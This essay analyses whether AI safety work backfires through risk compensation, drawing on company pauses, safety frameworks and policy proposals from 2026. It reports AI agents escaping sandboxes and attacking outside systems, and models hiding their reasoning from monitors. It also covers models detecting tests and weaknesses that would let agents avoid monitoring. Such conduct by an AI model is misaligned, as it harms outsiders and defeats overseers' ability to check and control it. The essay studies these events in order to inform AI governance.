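One weakness of the thought experiment is that companies would keep the safety techniques they already have. Shah accepted that the existence of human feedback training mattered, although he thought something like it would have been developed sooner or later. Taking away those techniques might slow companies down considerably, but partly because their products would become less useful. The experiment also covers only the speed of development, and a company could develop AI just as quickly while being more careful about what it released.

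Collman agreed with Shah's prediction but thought the question was too coarse. He didn't expect alarm to restrain the "move fast and break things" crowd. He preferred to ask who would make the important decisions in futures where humanity is likely to survive, how those people could gain influence, and what would help them choose the safer course.

This is a reasonable answer, but the reversal applies to careful people too. If they relax when a safety technique seems to work, they should become stricter when a new capability seems dangerous. In the futures Collman cares about most, capabilities research might therefore do less harm than he would expect from the behaviour of today's companies.

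He could reply that people will overlook many of the new dangers, just as he expects them to overlook existing ones. They would then trust safety techniques too much and worry too little about new capabilities, so safety work could backfire while capabilities research still did harm. That position would be consistent, but it relies on people making mistakes about AI, not just on their tendency to take more risk when they feel safer.

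### Defending danger because it causes alarm

Dai and Collman don't exempt capabilities research from this kind of reasoning. Dai puts it in the same category as safety work, and Collman lists faster capabilities progress among the harms that safety work might encourage. The climber argument applies to capabilities research too, since a jetpack would also give the climber further to fall.

Dai doesn't fully apply his reasoning to capabilities research. He assumes that leaders hold back systems with visible problems. If so, a capability advance that creates an obvious new problem should delay the release and leave more time for work on hidden problems. His claim that capabilities research brings the release forward makes sense for advances whose dangers leaders can't see, or when the company is waiting for the system to become more capable before releasing it.

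Some people defend capabilities research in this way. In an online discussion about whether people should avoid such work, one commenter argued that building capable AI sooner would provide direct evidence of any danger. They imagined an AI system committing murders before people caught it and shut it down. They hoped nobody would die this way, but pointed out that many industrial safety rules exist because workers were killed. They also thought less computing power would be available if dangerous AI arrived earlier.

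Another commenter asked about a plan that would probably make powerful AI arrive sooner, but had a 20 percent chance of delaying it by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. The commenter also supposed that the plan could bring real progress on alignment. Leaving that progress aside, if the plan brought powerful AI six months closer in the other 80 percent of cases, the delay would have to be at least two years to make up for the lost time on average.

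Someone else discussed whether programmes that bring people into AI safety had sped up AI. They thought that without the speed-up, the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them, but they still found it plausible that the programmes had done more harm than good.

Alarm alone can justify making AI more dangerous only if the caution it causes removes more risk than the research adds. That is an offset above 1, and showing it requires evidence as strong as showing that safety work backfires would. Sterri and Skjelbred's doubts about whether small accidents would lead to a ban apply here too.

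Collman accepts part of the case for alarm. He thinks that if reckless companies remain unconstrained, technical work reduces the risk mainly by drawing attention to near misses, and a technique that hides the symptoms of a deep problem probably does harm. But he sees value in avoiding an early catastrophe, because people would have more time to change their strategy. He adds that preventing everyday AI failures could help if it made AI better at helping society think through its problems.

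Even someone who believes that alarm is very effective has little reason to make AI more dangerous in order to cause it. Researchers can instead demonstrate a dangerous behaviour in a small model under controlled conditions, or explain a hidden problem to the people in charge. If leaders would respond to a real danger by holding back, a convincing demonstration should produce some of the same caution with much less added risk.

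## Which added premises would single out AI safety work

The three-step argument fails for AI as it fails for seat belts, because its premises don't show that the added risk is at least as large as the risk removed. A critic can try to fill the gap with facts about AI. Four candidates have come up in the disputes so far:

- *Restraint.* Danger is holding developers back, so they will go further once their systems look safer.
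- *False reassurance.* Safety work lowers perceived risk by more than it lowers actual risk.
- *Irreversibility.* A single failure could leave nobody able to correct the mistake.
- *A better alternative.* People could get a stronger safety measure, but weaker work takes its place.

To single out AI safety work, a premise must show that the work might do harm, and the same objection must not apply to whatever the critic prefers. The premise must also not justify capabilities research.

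### Whether danger holds developers back

Restraint is the gap between what a developer would build or deploy if safety were no concern and what it actually builds or deploys. In 2024 Trammell guessed that AI companies showed little of it yet, and a commenter on his essay thought they might never show much. If they continue at full speed until AI either succeeds or kills everyone, nobody will ever compensate for safety work, and the work will be purely good. Commenters on Dai's post doubted that leaders would stop even for problems they could see. One said that people with the right incentives can be amazingly good at not noticing obvious problems.

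Since then companies have held back in ways that are hard to explain if danger doesn't matter to them. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that OpenAI then stopped training its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. A week into that pause it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic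 CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic said in an August 2026 post that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. By the end of November it had also postponed the pretraining of its next advanced model and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement. If so, a company can hold back because of a danger it expects, and not only in response to an incident.

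These events count against the view that leaders never halt over visible problems, but there is also good evidence on the other side. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that safety testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She also points out that since 2025 OpenAI's own rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

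### How far below the ceiling they are

For safety work to backfire in Trammell's model, a developer has to be far below its capability ceiling, but the pauses of 2026 were mostly short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the technology blog Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic kept releasing products all autumn. But it also cites Amodei's October statement that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

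Trammell measures the distance to the ceiling in value, not time. Suppose the value of the best system a company could deploy doubles every year. A company six weeks behind its ceiling then has a system worth 92 percent of the best it could deploy, and a company four months behind has one worth 79 percent. If danger rises in proportion to value, closing the gap would increase the danger by 8 percent at the first company and 26 percent at the second. Under the backfire condition from the road example, a technique that cuts the danger of every system by more than 8 percent can't backfire at the first company, even if the company uses it to reach the ceiling. At the second company, the technique has to cut the danger by more than 21 percent to rule out a backfire.

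Many useful safety techniques would pass that test, but the calculation depends on its assumptions. If value doubles every four months, a company that is four months behind is at half its ceiling, and a technique has to halve the danger to rule out a backfire. Danger may also rise faster than value. GPT-6.1 Astra might be only slightly more useful than the model before it but much more likely to act without permission, in which case a small increase in value would add a lot of risk.

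So Trammell's guess that restraint would grow looks right, but there is little sign yet that companies are far below their ceilings. The critic's premise is stronger than it was in 2024, and it may become stronger if companies build systems they are afraid to release at all.

### Safety frameworks make compensation official

Many AI companies have a safety framework, a written policy on the safeguards required before the company goes ahead with a system of a given capability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. When early tests suggested that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, OpenAI applied its strictest controls to work on the model. Help Net Security reports that some of this work met the new standards in August, while a significant number of projects stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

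Under a framework like this, better safeguards lead to more capable systems by design. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that he expected confidence in safety to play a greater part in setting the pace of AI development, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. This gives critics strong support for the claim that developers do riskier things when they perceive less risk.

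Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a system only if the chance of serious harm is 2 percent or less. It is holding back a system with a 6 percent chance. A new technique cuts this to 2 percent, so the company releases it, and the public faces a 2 percent risk instead of none. The people who wrote the framework would consider this a success, because they thought the system's benefits were worth a 2 percent risk. A critic who disagrees is objecting to the limit, since the same technique would not have led to a release if the limit were 0.1 percent.

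Now suppose a rival releases a dangerous system first, and the company uses an exception in its framework to release its own despite a 6 percent risk. The technique then cuts the risk from 6 to 2 percent. The exceptions that make frameworks less trustworthy therefore also weaken the case against safety work. A critic can't consistently claim both that companies will ignore their own safety rules and that safety work does harm by satisfying those rules.

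Some safeguards also slow a company down. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and the company said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Such slowdowns work against risk compensation and could offset some of the effect of the extra confidence that monitoring provides.

### Resuming after a pause

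During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If OpenAI resumed because of the fixes, this was risk compensation, but it was also the purpose of the pause. We would need to know what OpenAI would have done without the fixes to tell whether they raised or lowered total risk.

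The numbers in the table are invented. Training has a 4 percent chance of causing a serious incident without the fixes and a 1 percent chance with them.

| Chance that the company would have stayed paused without the fixes | Overall risk without the fixes | Overall risk with the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 75% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 1% |

The fixes increase risk only if the company was more than 75 percent likely to stay paused without them. That is hard to believe of a company under heavy competitive pressure, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have done.

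Researchers could learn more from safeguards that arrive late for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose a supplier delivers security equipment two months late. If the company then starts training two months late, it was waiting for the equipment. If it starts on the original date, timely delivery would have reduced the risk without bringing training forward. Researchers could also compare two companies with equally capable models when only one company has a particular safeguard.

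Both comparisons need reliable dates, which outsiders rarely have. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. It still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

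Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. His main aim is to let governments enforce limits, but the reports would also help measure risk compensation. If the share of computing power used for capabilities research tended to jump soon after a company finished a new safeguard, and not at other times, the company had probably been waiting for those safeguards.

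Anthropic may soon provide a small test of whether it waits until its safeguards are ready. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could postpone pretraining further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A second delay would be good evidence that the company does wait. We would learn much less if pretraining started on time, because the safeguards might be ready by then.

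### Safeguards that look better than they are

A developer that is holding back, but judges its safeguards correctly, at least knows what risk it is taking. False reassurance removes this protection. It can also lead the developer to add more risk than the safeguards remove, rather than offsetting only part of their benefit, because the developer is responding to an improvement that is partly imaginary.

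Some incidents in 2026 are plausible examples. KTVU lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests of the models' hacking skills. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model access to the internet. The companies presumably ran such tests because they trusted the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to stop a program from reaching anything outside it, to keep the models away from real targets. If so, people trusted a safety measure too much, did something dangerous because of it, and harmed outsiders.

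But we don't know how many tests the companies would have run without sandboxes. Suppose a company accepts an average of one escape a year. Without a sandbox, an agent has a 10 percent chance of escaping in each test, so the company runs 10 tests a year. A sandbox cuts the chance to 1 percent. The table shows what happens after the company adds one.

| | Escapes the company expects | Tests per year | Actual average number of escapes |
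|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Sandbox, judged correctly | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Sandbox that the company thinks is ten times as good as it is | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

The overrated sandbox makes escapes ten times as common. But if a company would have run 1,000 tests anyway, the sandbox cuts its escapes from about 100 a year to 10, even if the company overrates it just as badly.

Monitoring can also mislead developers. OpenAI's research in 2025 showed that a model that knows it is being monitored can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning, as The Straits Times notes. A company that trained a model until its reasoning looked harmless might therefore reduce the signs of bad behaviour more than the behaviour itself. In October 2026 the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could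 have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The release of Astra is different. Rodriguez says that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. Both facts make the tests less trustworthy, but the testers noticed and warned OpenAI. A company that releases a model after such a warning has chosen to accept the uncertainty rather than been falsely reassured by its tests, and safety work is most useful with a company that was going to press ahead anyway. The same release can't be strong evidence both that tests reassure leaders too much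 and that leaders don't need reassurance.

Officials could also place too much trust in safety work. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, discusses rules that let a company deploy a model if it can convince auditors that the model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that there will be great pressure to approve one anyway. He expects companies to continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". He also warns that blocking public releases could create a false sense of security, because people would know less about what the newest models can do.

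These are predictions, and the public doesn't seem reassured so far. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. That doesn't show whether company leaders overrate a particular technique. To test this directly, researchers could ask leaders to forecast how many incidents would occur with and without a safeguard, and then count the incidents. If leaders expected the safeguard to cut incidents from 20 to 2, and it cut them from 20 to 10, perceived risk would have fallen almost twice as far as actual risk. Companies could run this test now for small incidents such as sandbox escapes, but not for a catastrophe.

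### A failure that nobody can correct

Collman worries more about AI than about other technologies partly because one failure could be final. This makes any mistake much worse, but it doesn't by itself change the offset.

Suppose a technique would cut the chance of a disaster from 10 to 5 percent if nobody reacted, but people's reaction offsets 0.4 of that reduction, so the chance falls only to 7 percent. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the technique reduces expected deaths from 100 to 70. If it would kill all 8 billion people, expected deaths fall from 800 million to 560 million. The technique helps in both cases, and it helps far more when the disaster would kill everyone. If people's reaction instead raised the chance to 12 percent, the technique would do harm in both cases.

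Irreversibility can affect the offset indirectly, by making developers more careful. In Trammell's model, a developer that considers the catastrophe worse has a higher k. With k = 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 gave an offset of about 1.8. With k = 1.5, the developer responds to the same doubling by raising its capability from 0.5 to 2.5, and the probability of survival falls from 0.78 to 0.54. Without that response, the probability would have risen to 0.88, so the offset is about 3.3.

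The more worried developer is still safer than the less worried one, both before and after the extra safety work. But because it was holding back more, it has more caution to give up. A company that ignores the possibility of a final catastrophe, or thinks it can't happen, won't relax in this way. The larger offset therefore depends on developers already holding back, which the critic has to show separately.

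Irreversibility also makes it harder to find out that a safety measure is backfiring. Hirschman relied on governments being able to notice and correct such effects. Suppose a measure would prevent 10 units of harm a year if nobody reacted to it. There is an 80 percent chance that its offset is 0.2 and it prevents 8 units a year, and a 20 percent chance that its offset is 5 and it adds 40 units a year. If officials can recognise a backfire after a year and withdraw the measure, they can expect it to prevent 56 units of harm over ten years. If they can't, they can expect it to add 16 units.

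This is a good reason to be more cautious about safety measures that nobody can check. But the measure does harm only because the example includes a substantial chance of a huge offset. If the worse possibility were an offset of 1.5, the measure would add 5 units a year in that case, and officials could still expect it to prevent 54 units over the ten years, even if they never noticed the problem.

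People could correct the failures of 2026. Companies found them, paused and changed their systems, though sometimes slowly. Google's model broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Developers may learn a lot from such incidents about sandboxes and passwords, but less about an AI system that waits until nobody can stop it.

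Westover compares waiting for clear evidence of danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. This is a strong argument for slowing down early, but it counts against better brakes only if they would tempt the driver to go faster.

The possibility of a final failure also doesn't count against safety work more than against the alternatives. A failure could be final if it began with capabilities research, or with developers dangerously rushing to catch up after a ban collapsed.

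### A stronger measure that weaker work displaces

Safety work can do harm even with an offset of 0 if it prevents a better measure. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent, and a technique would lower it to 24 percent. A stronger measure, such as an international agreement, would lower it to 10 percent, but working on the technique would rule out the agreement. The work would then guarantee a 6-point reduction in risk but remove the chance of a 20-point reduction, so it would do harm only if the agreement had otherwise been more than 30 percent likely. If the technique lowered the risk by just 1 point, the work would do harm whenever the agreement had otherwise been more than 5 percent likely.

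Shah put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5 percent. With odds that low, useful technical work is worth doing even if it ends all hope of a ban. The same may not be true of nearly useless work, which is roughly how Collman sees debate.

Support for slowing down has grown since then, which may have made a strong measure more likely. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risk can keep up. In November he proposed a law that would let the government block the training or release of models that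 posed an unacceptable risk.

But supporting a slowdown does not mean supporting a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco that developers should perhaps slow down. He expects governments to attempt something soon, but says no one knows what it would involve and fears that policymakers will choose a flawed version. This gives little reason to raise Shah's estimate for a complete ban, but it does suggest that a critic can now propose weaker limits as the better alternative, because some of them now look much more achievable.

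Researchers at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much several of these measures would delay advanced AI. Some of the estimates come from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes limiting the share of computing power a company may use for capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company starts out using 64 percent.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
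|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait before a company uses a new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | Lifland |
| A 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates are uncertain and don't all refer to the same milestone. The two for waiting periods concern the full automation of AI research and assume that companies would keep waiting as AI improved. Still, the estimated delays differ so much between measures that displacement could matter a great deal. If we cared only about delay, it would be a mistake to accept Anthropic's postponement in exchange for even a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of a cap, since 1 percent of a year is more than three days.

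There is no evidence that anyone made such an exchange. Anthropic postponed pretraining to improve security and alignment, not to gain three days, and Amodei announced it in the same essay that called for new laws. Over the year, companies moved more staff to safety work while demands for regulation grew. The summer's incidents probably increased both, so safety work may still weaken those demands, but any such effect wasn't strong enough to stop political support from growing.

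The clearest risk of displacement comes from rules that depend on safeguards. Westover would rather limit AI research directly, for instance by forbidding companies to use a new model for AI research until six months after they build it. A company can't escape this limit by making its models look safer. He still wants companies to do more technical safety work during the slowdown, as long as it doesn't improve capabilities too much.

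The better alternative also has to be achievable. ChinaTalk gives another reason to think the United States could slow down alone and keep its lead. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than people might expect. Lifland is less hopeful about slowing down alone, because he thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

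Pursuing the stronger measure can also displace the weaker one. The writer Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause, but he objects to telling careful companies and employees to stop regardless of what others do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a global pause probably won't happen, and that these demands would leave the world worse prepared if it doesn't. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees, and thinks that without a very good reason to continue, people should stop helping to build something that might kill everyone.

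Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a global pause from 5 to 8 percent. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent with a pause and 30 percent without one, but the campaign also persuades careful people to leave the AI companies, which raises the risk without a pause to 31 percent. The overall risk rises from 29 to 29.3 percent because a pause is still unlikely, so the added danger without one outweighs the benefit of making one more likely. A critic who opposes technical work because it might prevent a pause also has to consider that campaigning for a pause could increase the overall risk.

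### Which combination would be selective

The table shows how each premise bears on the main kinds of intervention.

| Added premise | Technical safety work | Evaluations | Safeguard rules | Capability caps | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Counts against work that leads to the release of a withheld system | Counts against passes that lead to such a release | Counts against rules that let developers go further once they comply | Spares a cap that stays in place | Makes it look less harmful |
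| False reassurance | Counts against techniques that hide faults | Counts against tests that people overrate | Counts against approvals that people overrate | Spares a cap unless officials relax it too soon | Leaves it harmful, because people overlook new dangers |
| Irreversibility | Raises the stakes | Raises the stakes | Raises the stakes | Raises the stakes | Raises the stakes |
| A better alternative | Counts against work that displaces something stronger | Counts against tests that people accept instead of limits | Counts against rules that pass instead of a cap | Counts against a cap that passes instead of a ban | Has little bearing on it |

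If developers hold back when they see danger, safety work can backfire without any of the other premises, but this premise by itself also makes capabilities research look less harmful. Adding the premise that developers are falsely reassured removes that implication, provided that they overlook new dangers as well as trusting safeguards too much. Even then, the argument does not apply to a firm cap on capability.

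The premises of restraint and false reassurance together therefore make the argument selective, but they don't single out technical safety work, because the argument counts equally against evaluations and safeguard rules that have the same effect. It also covers only a small part of technical safety work. For it to apply, the developer must be holding back a more dangerous system, be likely to keep holding it back without the new technique, and overrate the technique. Releasing the system must then add more danger than the technique removes elsewhere. The argument doesn't apply to research that exposes faults, safeguards for systems that people already use, or techniques for companies that would have gone ahead anyway.

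The better-alternative premise can be selective in another way, since it counts against weak measures but not against the strongest one people could get. It applies only to work that reduces the chance of getting the stronger measure, and only if that chance was large enough to be worth protecting.

The narrow target might look like the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back partly because of its unauthorised behaviour. Suppose researchers had found a training method that stopped this behaviour in OpenAI's tests but not in ordinary use. OpenAI might have released the model believing it had solved the problem, and the method would then have done harm. If the method had worked in ordinary use too, OpenAI might also have released the model, but the critic would have to show that the model's remaining dangers outweighed the method's benefits everywhere else.
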